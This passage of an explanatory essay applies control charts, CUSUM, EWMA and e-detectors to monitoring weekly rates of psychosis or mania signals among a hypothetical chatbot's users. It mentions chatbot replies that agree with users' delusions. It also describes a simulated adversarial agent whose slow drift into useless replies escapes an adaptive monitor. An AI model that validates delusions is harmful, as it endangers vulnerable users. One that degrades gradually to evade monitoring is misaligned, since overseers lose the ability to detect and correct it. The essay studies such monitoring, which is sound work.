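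Another popular rule signals drift when six points in a row all rise or all fall. Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, tested a trend rule of this kind on simulated data and found it "virtually useless" for detecting a steady drift. A likely reason is that chance variation hides a small weekly change. If the invented service's underlying count rose by one flag a week, it would be up by 52 after a year, almost enough to reach the upper limit. But chance typically moves each week's count by about 18, so the count would still fall from the previous week in about 48% of weeks.

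Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, recommend two rules that need only a centre line. One signals when the longest run on one side of the line is unusually long, and the other when the points cross the line unusually few times. The thresholds depend on the number of points. With 24 points, the first rule signals at a run of more than eight and the second at fewer than eight crossings. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports results for the pair on 2,000 simulated 24-point charts, 1,000 of which contained a lasting shift of two standard deviations. The rules signalled on 885 of the charts with a shift and 73 of those without one.

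A signal was therefore about 12 times as likely on a chart with a shift as on one without. But if only one chart in 20 contained a shift, only about 39% of signals would be real. The simulated shifts were also large and sudden, whereas Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen say that slow trends and waves are more common in their hospital work. Run rules make a chart more sensitive to small lasting shifts, but Woodall (2006) notes in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts are more sensitive still.

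### When the classifier reads everyone

Suppose the invented service had 800 million weekly users and its classifier ran on all their conversations. The classifier would flag about 1.25 million people a week, and the p-chart's limits would narrow to 0.1556% and 0.1564%.

The chart would then signal whenever the count rose or fell by about 3,350 flags, or 0.27% of its usual level. A drop in the classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.8995% would add about 4,000 false flags, enough to trigger a signal. Almost any small change in what people were writing about that week would also trigger one.

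The formula goes wrong because it assumes that p is exactly the same every week, so it allows for chance in which users get flagged but not for changes in the underlying rate. Chance variation is large enough to hide those changes in a small sample, but it almost disappears in a count of 800 million people, leaving the changes visible.

Hospital data show the same problem at a smaller scale. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 20 weeks of figures for English emergency departments, which handled about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. The weekly figure stayed between 94.6% and 96.2%, a range few managers would find alarming. But the p-chart's limits for these data are about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them.

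Overdispersion means more variation between periods than random sampling alone would produce. *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* (Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues, 2013) explains that traditional charts for counts account only for the variation within each period. It warns that the resulting narrow limits can lead people to take the wrong action.

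Overdispersion is obvious in very large samples, but it can also appear in small ones. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a study of intravenous fluids for children at three hospital sites, found significant overdispersion with only about 3,500 orders in total.

### Why one week differs from the next

People use chatbots for different things at different times. Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations with its chatbot Copilot from January to September 2025, and IBM describes weekly and seasonal patterns in that analysis. According to TechRadar's *AI chatbots are now integrated 'into the full texture of human life,'* programming peaked on weekdays, gaming rose at weekends and education topics dipped over the summer. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) reports a clear peak in conversations about relationships on Valentine's Day.

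These changes in topic do not measure psychosis or mania. They matter for the hypothetical service because about 200 of its 312 flags are false, and the number of false flags depends on what healthy users write.

A daily chart would show the full weekday pattern. A weekly chart avoids much of it because every week contains each day once, but public holidays still affect the chart by making a working day more like a Sunday. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot and found that use varied by device and time of day. An operator that sampled at night one week and in the afternoon the next would therefore add variation through its sampling.

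School terms can change the flagged rate by changing the denominator. Suppose a tenth of the invented service's healthy users were students who stopped using it in the summer, while all the ill users kept using it. A sample of 200,000 would then contain about 156 ill people instead of 140. The classifier would flag about 324 users instead of 312, a rise of 4%, although nobody had become ill.

News coverage can have an effect of similar size. If a widely read story about chatbots and delusions led one healthy user in 20,000 to write something that the classifier wrongly flagged, the sample would contain ten extra flags, a rise of 3%.

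Repeat users matter most when the operator counts conversations instead of people. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people with higher and lower scores on a depression questionnaire. Conversations about mental health made up 5.7% of the higher scorers' history and 3.1% of the lower scorers', with a similar gap in their most recent two weeks, so these conversations are not spread evenly among users. If 312 flagged conversations came from about 31 people with ten each, the arrival or departure of one person would change the count by ten. The standard deviation of the count would be about 56 conversations, compared with about 18 if each conversation came from a different person.

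The mix of users also changes over longer periods. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that trends across the whole population of Bing Copilot users reflected differences between earlier and later adopters.

### Laney's p-prime chart

According to Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, Western Electric's engineers knew about overdispersion in the 1950s. They advised ignoring the formula and using an individuals chart, which estimates the spread from the differences between successive points. This works if every sample is the same size. If the sizes vary a lot, the chart's straight limits are too narrow for small samples and too wide for large ones.

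Laney's p-prime chart, written p′, keeps limits that vary with sample size but scales them by the spread in the data. Laney quotes the statistician Donald Wheeler's question, "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?" The calculation starts by expressing each week's distance from the average in the p-chart's own standard deviations:

z = (week's rate − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

If sampling were the only source of variation, z would have a standard deviation of 1. To check, the analyst takes the absolute difference between each z and the one before it, averages these differences, and divides by 1.128, which is the average gap between two random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result, σz, multiplies the width of the limits:

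limits = p ± 3 × σz × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the emergency department data, σz is about 10.6. The limits widen to about 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

Now suppose that the invented service's underlying flagged rate varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 5% of its own value, or 0.0078 percentage points. The 5% is invented, but it is smaller than the variation in the emergency departments, where the share of patients who waited longer than four hours varied by about 9% of its own value.

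The variance from sampling and the variance between weeks add together:

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/n + (0.05p)²)

With a full count of 800 million users, sampling variation is negligible and the limits become about 0.133% and 0.179%. The p-chart's limits would be about 56 times too narrow, so about 96% of ordinary weeks would fall outside them. The table shows how the limits depend on the number of users whose conversations the classifier processes each week.

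| Users per week | p-chart limits | Limits if the underlying rate varies by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.103% to 0.209% | 0.098% to 0.214% |
| 200,000 | 0.130% to 0.182% | 0.121% to 0.191% |
| 2 million | 0.148% to 0.164% | 0.131% to 0.181% |
| 800 million | 0.1556% to 0.1564% | 0.133% to 0.179% |

Going from 200,000 users to 800 million means reading 4,000 times as many people's conversations but narrows the realistic limits by only a third. Going from 2 million to 800 million narrows them by 6%. The two sources of variation are equal at about 400 flags a week, which the service would reach with about 256,000 users. Beyond a few million users, more data hardly improves the overall chart, though it allows separate charts for age groups, countries or versions of the chatbot.

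The control limits need some correction even for the ordinary sample of 200,000. If the underlying rate varied by 5%, a p-chart would give a false alarm about every 41 weeks instead of every seven years.

According to the textbook chapter, Laney recommends the p-prime chart as a safe default because σz is close to 1 when there is no overdispersion, so the chart looks like an ordinary p-chart. The I′-chart that Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed describe gives the same limits for proportions and also works for measurements such as average hours of use. But both methods must estimate the spread from a limited number of weeks. With 25 weeks of data, the estimate will typically be off by almost a fifth, so the invented service's limits could easily be noticeably too narrow or too wide.

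Laney's method also multiplies the sampling error, when adding to it might be better. If half of the 800 million users stayed away over a holiday, the p-prime limits for that week would widen to 0.123% and 0.189% for no good reason, since sampling error would still be negligible with 400 million users. A random-effects model, which adds a separate variance for the differences between weeks, would leave the limits where they were. Mohammed and Laney (2006), in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, report that the statistician David Spiegelhalter preferred random effects on balance, and they offer Laney's chart as an alternative. Laney's chart is easier to calculate, and the choice hardly matters if the sample size is the same every week.

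### Do wider limits hide real trouble?

For a service with 800 million users, an upper limit of 0.179% allows about 187,000 flags a week above the usual count. If every extra flag came from a real increase in illness, about 234,000 more people would be showing signs of psychosis or mania, a rise of more than 40%. A critic could fairly say that the operator had classified a public health disaster as ordinary variation.

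Hospital audits face a similar objection. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared outcomes at 41 hospitals treating acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart conditions that includes heart attacks. Several hospitals stood out before the results were corrected for overdispersion, but only one triggered an alert for poor results afterwards. The correction does not prove that the other hospitals were safe, because some of the extra variation may have come from differences in care as well as differences in patients. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a Dutch study of intensive care units, widened its outer limits for overdispersion in every year it covered, but also examined differences in deaths among the units inside those limits.

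The narrow limits would not solve the critic's problem, however. If an alarm went off in 96% of ordinary weeks, staff could not use it to tell a disaster from a school holiday and would soon learn to ignore it. The wide limits reflect how much the rate actually varies. They apply to single weeks, so a lasting rise of 20% could still show up as a long run of points above the centre line.

The objection is stronger when the operator has not asked why the weeks differ. If a faulty update raised the rate for three weeks of the baseline period until it was withdrawn, those weeks could inflate σz and make the next faulty update harder to detect. The operator should look for causes first, and widen the limits only for the variation that remains. The best way to widen them is not settled. Woodall wrote in 2006 that many questions about adjusting charts for overdispersion remained unresolved, and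 20 years later Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed still call for more evaluation of their own method.

### Seasons and neighbouring weeks

Some of the variation between weeks is predictable, and an operator can remove it. Suppose the invented service's flagged rate runs 2% above its average during the 39 weeks of school term and 6% below it during the 13 weeks of holiday. The expected rate is then 0.159% in term and 0.147% in the holidays. A reading of 0.180% deserves more attention in a holiday week, when it is 23% above the expected rate, than in term, when it is 13% above.

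The operator can plot each week's rate as a percentage of the expected rate and calculate the limits from those percentages. If removing the school calendar's effect reduces the variation from 5% to about 3.6%, the limits for the full count would lie about 0.017 percentage points from the expected rate instead of 0.023. This would narrow the limits by more than a quarter, which no increase in sample size could do.

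Seasonal adjustment needs at least two or three years of data, because one year can't show whether a rise in May is seasonal or due to chance. Few chatbots stay the same for that long. Adjustment can also make a recurring harm look normal. If distress rises during every exam period, the rise will count as expected on the adjusted chart, even though students in crisis need help just as much then as at any other time.

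Even after this adjustment, a high week may tend to be followed by another, because an episode of mania can last for weeks and a news story can fade slowly. This autocorrelation makes the limits on Laney's chart too narrow, because the chart estimates σz from the differences between successive weeks, which are small when neighbouring weeks are alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between one week and the next, the limits would be only about 70% as wide as they should be. About 3.4% of ordinary weeks would fall outside them instead of 0.27%, often several in a row. Run rules would also give more false alarms, because eight successive weeks above the average would no longer be rare.

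A common remedy for correlation between successive weeks is to predict each week's rate from the previous week's and chart the prediction error. If the correlation is 0.5, the predicted rate is the long-run average plus half of the previous week's departure from it. For example, if the long-run average is 0.156% and last week's rate was 0.170%, the predicted rate for this week is 0.163%.

This also weakens the signal from a lasting change. If the flagged rate rose permanently by 0.020 points, the first week's rate would be 0.020 points above its prediction, but later weeks' rates would be only about 0.010 above theirs, because each prediction would include half of the rise. An operator that cares mainly about lasting changes may do better to plot the rate itself, with limits calculated from its overall standard deviation in a stable baseline period.

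### Counts per unit of exposure

A p-chart counts each user once, as flagged or not. Some events can happen to the same user several times, and these need a u-chart, which plots events per unit of exposure. *Perspectives in Pediatric Ambulatory Anesthesia* describes a surgical centre that used one for phone calls from families after an operation, since a family may call more than once. With u as the average number of events per unit and n as the number of units, the limits are:

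limits = u ± 3√(u/n)

Suppose the invented service's classifier also looks for replies that agree with a delusion, and finds 120 a week among 4 million messages from the sampled users. The rate is 30 per million messages, and the limits are about 22 and 38. In a week with only 2 million messages, the limits would widen to about 18 and 42.

The formula assumes independent events, but one long conversation might contain 20 such replies. Laney's correction works the same way here and produces a U′-chart.

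### Outcomes too rare for a percentage

Confirmed outcomes, such as a hospital admission that clinicians have linked to a user's conversations, may be so rare that the weekly rate is nearly always zero. If the invented service learned of one such admission every 70 days on average, about 90% of weeks would have none. Plotting the gap between consecutive events is more informative. A t-chart plots this gap as time, and a g-chart plots it as the number of users, conversations or other opportunities for the event. The g stands for geometric, the distribution these counts follow when every opportunity carries the same small risk.

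When the rate rises, the gaps between admissions tend to get shorter, but a single short gap is weak evidence. If admissions occur at random, the chance that a gap is shorter than t days is 1 − e^(−t/70). On an ordinary control chart, the chance of a point falling beyond a given limit is 0.00135, and a gap would have to be shorter than about 2.3 hours to be that unlikely. The usual three-standard-deviation formula works even less well, because the standard deviation of the gaps is about as large as their average, so the lower limit is below zero.

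So an operator has to look at several gaps together. Woodall describes a 1978 method for monitoring birth defects that signals when a set number of successive gaps are all shorter than a threshold. For the invented service, half of all gaps would be shorter than about 49 days. A rule that signals after five such gaps in a row would give a false alarm about every 12 years. If the rate of admissions doubled, the rule would signal after 13 admissions on average, or about 15 months. Woodall prefers a CUSUM because it uses the exact length of every gap, while this rule uses only whether each gap is short.

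The choice between measuring gaps in time and in users matters for a growing service. If the number of users doubled while each person's risk stayed the same, the average time between admissions would fall from 70 days to 35, and a t-chart would eventually signal. A g-chart would stay level because the average number of users between admissions would not change.

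## Detecting small shifts that last

A Shewhart chart compares each week's flagged rate with its limits and, apart from the run rules, ignores earlier weeks. It signals a large jump quickly but can take a long time to signal a small, lasting rise.

Suppose the invented service's average rises 10%, from 312 flags a week to 343, and stays there. If all the extra flags were correct, the number of people in the sample showing signs of psychosis or mania would have risen by about 39, or 28%, from the usual 140.

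With only Poisson variation, one standard deviation is 17.7 flags, so the rise is 1.77 standard deviations. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the old average but only 1.23 above the new one. A normally distributed count exceeds the limit in 10.9% of weeks, so the average wait for a signal is 1/0.109, or about nine weeks. (A Poisson count varies slightly more when its average is higher, which shortens the wait to about eight.) In one case out of ten, the chart would still not have signaled after 20 weeks.

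But the average of nine independent weeks has only a third of the standard deviation of a single week. An average of 343 over nine weeks would therefore be strong evidence of a shift, because it would be more than five of these smaller standard deviations above 312.

### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up each week's excess over a reference value. If x is the week's count, K the reference value and H the threshold, the calculation is:

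new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − K)

The chart signals when the sum exceeds the threshold H. K is usually set halfway between the old average and the raised average that the operator wants to detect. For the invented service, K is 327.6 flags. Setting H to 50 flags gives the same false-alarm rate as the upper limit of the Shewhart (three-sigma) chart.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running average in which older weeks count for less and less:

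new average = λ × x + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ at 0.2, the latest week has a weight of 20%, the week before 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. After many weeks, the standard deviation of this average is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or one third, of the standard deviation for a single week. An upper limit set three of these smaller standard deviations above 312 is about 329.7.

In the example below, the rise begins in week 4. The CUSUM starts at 0 and the EWMA at 312.

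| Week | Flags | Flags minus 327.6 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | −22.6 | 0 | 310.6 |
| 2 | 333 | +5.4 | 5.4 | 315.1 |
| 3 | 310 | −17.6 | 0 | 314.1 |
| 4 | 349 | +21.4 | 21.4 | 321.1 |
| 5 | 336 | +8.4 | 29.8 | 324.0 |
| 6 | 322 | −5.6 | 24.2 | 323.6 |
| 7 | 357 | +29.4 | 53.6 | 330.3 |

Both charts signalled in week 7. No single week came near the 365 flags needed for a signal on the Shewhart chart, and none of the four Western Electric rules would have signalled either. The CUSUM's last zero, in week 3, also suggests when the change began.

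Without the floor at zero, a year of slightly low counts would push the CUSUM far below zero, and a later rise would have to cancel all of that before the chart could signal. Woodall notes that health researchers call this problem "credit" and engineers call it "inertia". An EWMA can have a mild form of it if the running average is low when the rise begins. But people can read an EWMA directly as an estimate of the current rate, whereas a CUSUM of 53.6 means little by itself.

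### Nine weeks against four

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses for a CUSUM in mobile networks, gives the average run length:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2θb) + 2θb − 1) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the average weekly excess over K, in standard deviations, and b is H, also in standard deviations, plus 1.166. For the invented service, b is 50/17.7 + 1.166, or about 4.0.

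Before the rise, the average count is 15.6 below K, so θ is −0.883. The formula gives (1,164 − 7.06 − 1)/1.56, or about 741 weeks on average until a false alarm. The upper limit of the Shewhart chart has the same false alarm rate, since a stable count exceeds it with probability 0.00135, or once in 741 weeks. After the rise, the average count is 15.6 above K, so θ is +0.883. The formula then gives (0.001 + 7.06 − 1)/1.56, or 3.9 weeks on average to detect the rise.

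Overdispersion makes both charts take longer to detect the rise. With the 5% variation between weeks from the previous section, the variance of the count is 312 + 15.6², and the standard deviation rises from 17.7 flags to 23.6. The same 10% rise is now 1.32 standard deviations. To keep one false alarm per 741 weeks, the operator has to widen the Shewhart limit and raise the CUSUM threshold to 88 flags.

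| Lasting rise in flags | Three-sigma chart, Poisson variation only | CUSUM, Poisson variation only | Three-sigma chart, with 5% variation between weeks | CUSUM, with 5% variation between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 weeks | 16 weeks | 103 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 10% | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | 21 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

In every row, the CUSUM is set to detect a 10% rise. It has little advantage over a Shewhart chart for a 20% rise, which both signal quickly, but it signals a 5% rise more than a year sooner when the rate is overdispersed. The CUSUM is very sensitive to errors in the estimated spread. If the operator kept the threshold of 50 flags despite the extra variation, it would give a false alarm about every 19 months instead of every 14 years.

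Correlation between neighbouring weeks would make false alarms even more frequent. If a news story keeps the count high for a month, the CUSUM adds up those weeks just as it would the first month of a permanent rise.

### Four charts on hospital data

Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, calculated how many patients a hospital would treat before each of four charts signalled a change. They set all four to give false alarms at about the same low rate, which was about one per 14,400 patients for an event that normally happens to 1% of patients.

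| Chart | Patients until a signal when the rate rises from 1% to 2% | Patients until a signal when the rate rises from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart with run rules | 1,000 | 600 |
| EWMA | 990 | 350 |
| CUSUM | 750 | 320 |
| g-chart | no signal possible | no signal possible |

The g-chart could not signal an increase because its lower limit was zero, the problem with short gaps described in the previous section. It took 2,400 patients to signal a fall from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 1,500 for the CUSUM.

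Even the CUSUM was slow to signal. At a rate of 2%, about 15 of the 750 patients seen before the signal would be harmed, roughly twice the usual number. The CUSUM's lead over the p-chart was also smaller than in the invented service, partly because the hospital p-chart used run rules.

The p-chart's performance also depends on how many patients each point includes. Neuburger and colleagues used 200 patients per point for the 1% rate. With 30 patients per point and no run rules, a p-chart would signal a rise to 3% after 150 patients, but it would also give a false alarm every 840 patients, so comparing charts on speed alone would be misleading.

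Their CUSUM scores patients one at a time. Each event adds to the sum and each patient without an event subtracts a little, with scores based on how likely that outcome is at the raised rate compared with the usual rate. If the invented service used this method to detect a doubling of its flagged rate, one flagged user would add as much to the sum as about 444 unflagged users subtract. There are about 640 unflagged users for every flagged one at the usual rate, so the sum tends to fall back to zero, but only about 320 at double the rate, so it tends to climb.

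The study also plotted real deaths after bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, where the expected death rate was 3%. The CUSUM signalled in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13, when eight consecutive months above the average triggered a run rule. No point on the p-chart crossed a three-sigma limit in 16 months. Data from one hospital can't establish which chart is best, but the order agrees with the calculations. Those calculations assume that the hospital knows its normal rate and that patients' outcomes are independent. Both assumptions are harder to make for a chatbot.

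### A false alarm is certain eventually

When an operator tests every week, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test, so it can't be fixed at 5% as it can for a single test. With one false alarm per 741 weeks on average, that chance is about 7% after one year and 97% after fifty.

Woodall points out that a test repeated without end is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis of no change. The chart will also eventually signal any lasting shift. Woodall therefore recommends judging charts in live monitoring by run length, which measures how long they take to give either kind of signal, instead of by error probabilities.

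Woodall cites other statisticians who prefer to state the probability of a false alarm over a chosen period. An operator planning to retire a model after a year could reasonably ask for a false alarm probability of 5% over 52 weeks. An average run length is easier to interpret for a service with no planned end.

Repeating a significance test as new data arrive, without correcting for the repetition, produces many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common way of checking whether an AI judge still agrees with people. The method reruns a test on recent scores whenever a new one arrives, and raises an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

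### Tests that allow repeated checking

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, was an early way to check data as they arrive. After each observation, the analyst calculates how many times more likely the data so far are under one hypothesis than under another. For the invented service, the hypotheses could be averages of 343 and 312 flags a week. An analyst who accepts a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10% chance of missing a real rise concludes that the average has risen when the ratio reaches about 18, and that it has not when the ratio falls to about 0.1. Between those values, the analyst waits for another week of data.

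A single test of this kind suits a drug trial better than a chatbot, because it can end in week 3 with the conclusion that nothing has changed and so miss a faulty update in week 30. A CUSUM solves this by restarting the test whenever the evidence favours no change. At the threshold of 50 flags, the data since the last restart are about 117 times more likely under the raised average than under the old one.

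Sequential tests are well developed in vaccine safety monitoring. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organisations, began in 1990. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, it added "rapid cycle analysis", frequent checks of incoming medical records, in 2005. Its usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which uses the raised rate that best fits the data instead of one chosen in advance. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied this test monthly, comparing illness after vaccination with earlier background rates.

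These programmes can control the total probability of a false alarm because they plan how much data each investigation will use. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes how each check uses part of the allowed probability, in proportion to the share of the information that has arrived. It also recommends following a signal with a large cohort study, because the quick analysis has limited ability to rule out other explanations.

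An early trial of the Datalink's system compared whole-cell vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis with the newer acellular ones. The researchers expected more seizures after the whole-cell vaccines but found fewer. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved. Similarly, a better classifier could increase the recorded rate of harm from a chatbot when the true rate hasn't changed, and a more sensitive chart would only raise the false alarm sooner.

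Sequential tests also assume that past data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". An operator who re-scores old conversations with a new classifier violates this assumption. The operator then has to recalculate the CUSUM from the beginning, and may find an alarm in a week that previously had none.

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each week, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average for its week. The operator can check it weekly, or stop at any time, without weakening this guarantee. The intervals have to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true average only at one time chosen in advance.

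### E-detectors

A CUSUM's false alarm rate usually depends on a model of the data, such as the Poisson distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proposed a method that needs much weaker assumptions. It works like a gambler who bets each week that the rate has risen, under rules that keep the gambler from expecting a profit while the rate is unchanged.

In one version, the gambler adds a new stake of 1 each week and bets everything:

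new wealth = (old wealth + 1) × this week's payoff

If the rate has not risen, the payoff averages at most 1, so the gambler's expected wealth at an alarm is no more than the expected number of stakes, one per week. If the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 741, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 741 weeks. This holds even if the weekly data are not normally distributed or independent.

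The guarantee makes detection slower. A threshold of 741 also works for a CUSUM that multiplies likelihood ratios, and in the invented service it would correspond to 69 flags instead of 50. The average wait after a 10% rise would then be about five weeks instead of four. That calculation still uses the Poisson model, and dropping the model would usually lengthen the wait further.

Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the point difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points, and required the average wait for a false alarm to be at least 1,000 games. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

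Weak assumptions can still fail. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-detectors gave alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. It recommends that anyone who advertises such a guarantee also publish how often the method gives alarms on clean data. In the invented service, the start of a school term could break the assumption by raising the average without any change in the chatbot or in users' health.

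### What the new methods for language models monitored

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, but their tests used exam questions, clinical notes and simulated agents. None of them detected a change in psychological harm.

Xie argues, without experiments, for treating deployment as process control. The proposed method scores each completed interaction, combines the scores into a running statistic, and raises an alarm the first time that statistic crosses a threshold. The score could be a refusal or a correction by a person. After an alarm, the operator might order an audit, switch to a fallback or suspend a feature. Xie adds that earlier guarantees about the model's reliability may no longer hold after a change and may have to be rebuilt.

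In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction-powered method like those mentioned earlier. At each step, the method received one question with a known answer and 15 that another model had labelled. It used the known answers to correct for the labelling model's mistakes, then calculated a confidence sequence for the monitored model's average error since the start. It raised an alarm when the lower bound exceeded the normal error rate by more than a set tolerance.

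In the language model test, the questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the known answers did so at about step 530. The extra 15 labels per step therefore shortened the delay only slightly, from about 250 steps to 220. A stronger labelling model brought the alarm forward to about step 450. False alarms stayed below the target rate.

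An average since the start has the problem of credit that Woodall describes, because earlier normal weeks offset later bad ones. Suppose the invented service had 100 normal weeks before its flagged rate rose by 10%, and its tolerance was a 5% rise in the average since the start. The average would take another 100 weeks to reach the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues reasonably aimed to detect persistent poor performance over the whole deployment, but an operator looking for a recent change would do better with a CUSUM.

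Li's method checks whether the judge has changed instead of the product. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. Since the product cannot affect those examples, a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of the judge with another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. The tests used ratings of helpfulness and summaries. For a sign as rare as psychosis, the fixed set, like the human-labelled examples discussed earlier, would be too small to reveal a small drop in specificity.

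A threshold that works for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected the planned drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. An operator would be wise to reset its threshold after replacing the chatbot, even if the old threshold worked well.

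With each of these methods, someone must choose the score in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that continually updates its estimate of what has changed. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions about the text, and an e-detector bets on how the answers will differ from those for a reference set of 30 examples. In an experiment with restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%, and the method learned to use a question about ambience.

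They also tested the method on notes that an AI system drafted for doctors at a San Francisco hospital around the date of a known update. The adaptive versions detected the change faster than the fixed ones. Many of the doctors thought the update had improved the notes, so the alarm was correct but did not indicate harm. The method monitored the drafts and the doctors' edits, not patients' health. A method like this might detect a new delusion spreading among a chatbot's users even if no taxonomy covers it, but a theme in 0.07% of users would be much harder to find than one in most reviews.

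In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, which was to stop a single bad answer or conversation while it is happening. They monitored errors in mathematics and harmful replies to people deliberately provoking the model. A simple threshold on a classifier's score did about as well as more complex sequential tests. The threshold's results depended heavily on the classifier, and it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in one set. Such a monitor could protect an individual user, but the operator might still not know whether the weekly rate of harm had changed.

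### When the agents themselves change

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied five simulated AI agents that learned by asking one another questions. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers plotted a summary of how the group's answers changed. A chart with a fixed baseline gave repeated alarms because of this ordinary learning, while one that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps gave few.

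They then made one agent start giving a useless reply. The adaptive chart signalled clearly when the agent switched over 10 steps. When the switch took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the data and it mostly did not signal, although the other agents' accuracy suffered more lasting damage.

Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM has the same difficulty if it takes its reference from recent data. If the invented service's average rose by one flag every four weeks, it would be 10% higher after about two and a half years, but never more than about three flags above the average of the previous 25 weeks. The CUSUM allows for 15.6 flags above the reference before it starts to accumulate evidence, so it would probably miss the rise. A CUSUM with a fixed reference would detect it, but would also react to every harmless change in how people use the chatbot. The researchers conjecture that no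 monitor can avoid this trade-off against every possible adversary. The simulated agent was an adversary, but distress could rise just as slowly without anyone intending it.

### Running many charts at once

An operator may want separate charts for each country, age group and version of the chatbot, but more charts produce more false alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm once every 741 weeks on average, 1,000 charts would give more than one a week. Woodall wrote in 2006 that there appeared to be no solution except to widen the control limits.

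Widening the alarm limits delays detection much less with a CUSUM than with a three-sigma chart. Suppose an operator has 20 charts, each with its own weekly sample of 200,000 users and only Poisson variation, and wants one false alarm per 741 weeks across all of them. Widening the limits enough to achieve this would increase the average wait to detect a 10% rise on one chart from four weeks to six with CUSUMs, but from nine weeks to 50 with three-sigma charts.

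Dividing one sample of 200,000 into 20 groups is less useful for detecting small changes, because each group has only about 16 flags a week. Separate charts are most useful when harm is concentrated in a few groups. If the flagged rate doubled in one of the 20 groups, the total would rise by 5%, and the CUSUM for the whole service would take about 16 weeks to signal. A Shewhart chart for that group would take about three weeks, even with a limit strict enough for 20 charts.

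Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with ordinary control charts. If nothing has changed on any chart, a false alarm will still come eventually, and an operator who stops to report it will report only false discoveries, however long the wait was. Controlling the rate at every possible stopping time would require an infinite average run length before a false alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes how, under stricter control, the threshold can keep rising and make a late change very slow to detect.

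Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call "error over patience". One of their procedures uses an e-detector for each chart and lowers the threshold when several charts have high values at once. With 20 charts and a limit of 1/741 per week, a single chart would need to reach 14,820 to signal, but five charts could all signal at 2,964. The lower threshold helps detect a faulty chatbot update, which would probably affect several countries at once. A fault in a shared classifier could also trigger several charts, so five simultaneous alarms would be strong evidence of a change but not of five separate increases in illness.

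## Setting a baseline while the users and the product change

The charts so far have compared each week's count with a normal level of 312 flags. A real operator would have to estimate that level from a baseline period in which the chatbot, its users and the classifier all stayed much the same. Those conditions would also have to continue during live monitoring, or the baseline average would be a poor guide to what is normal.

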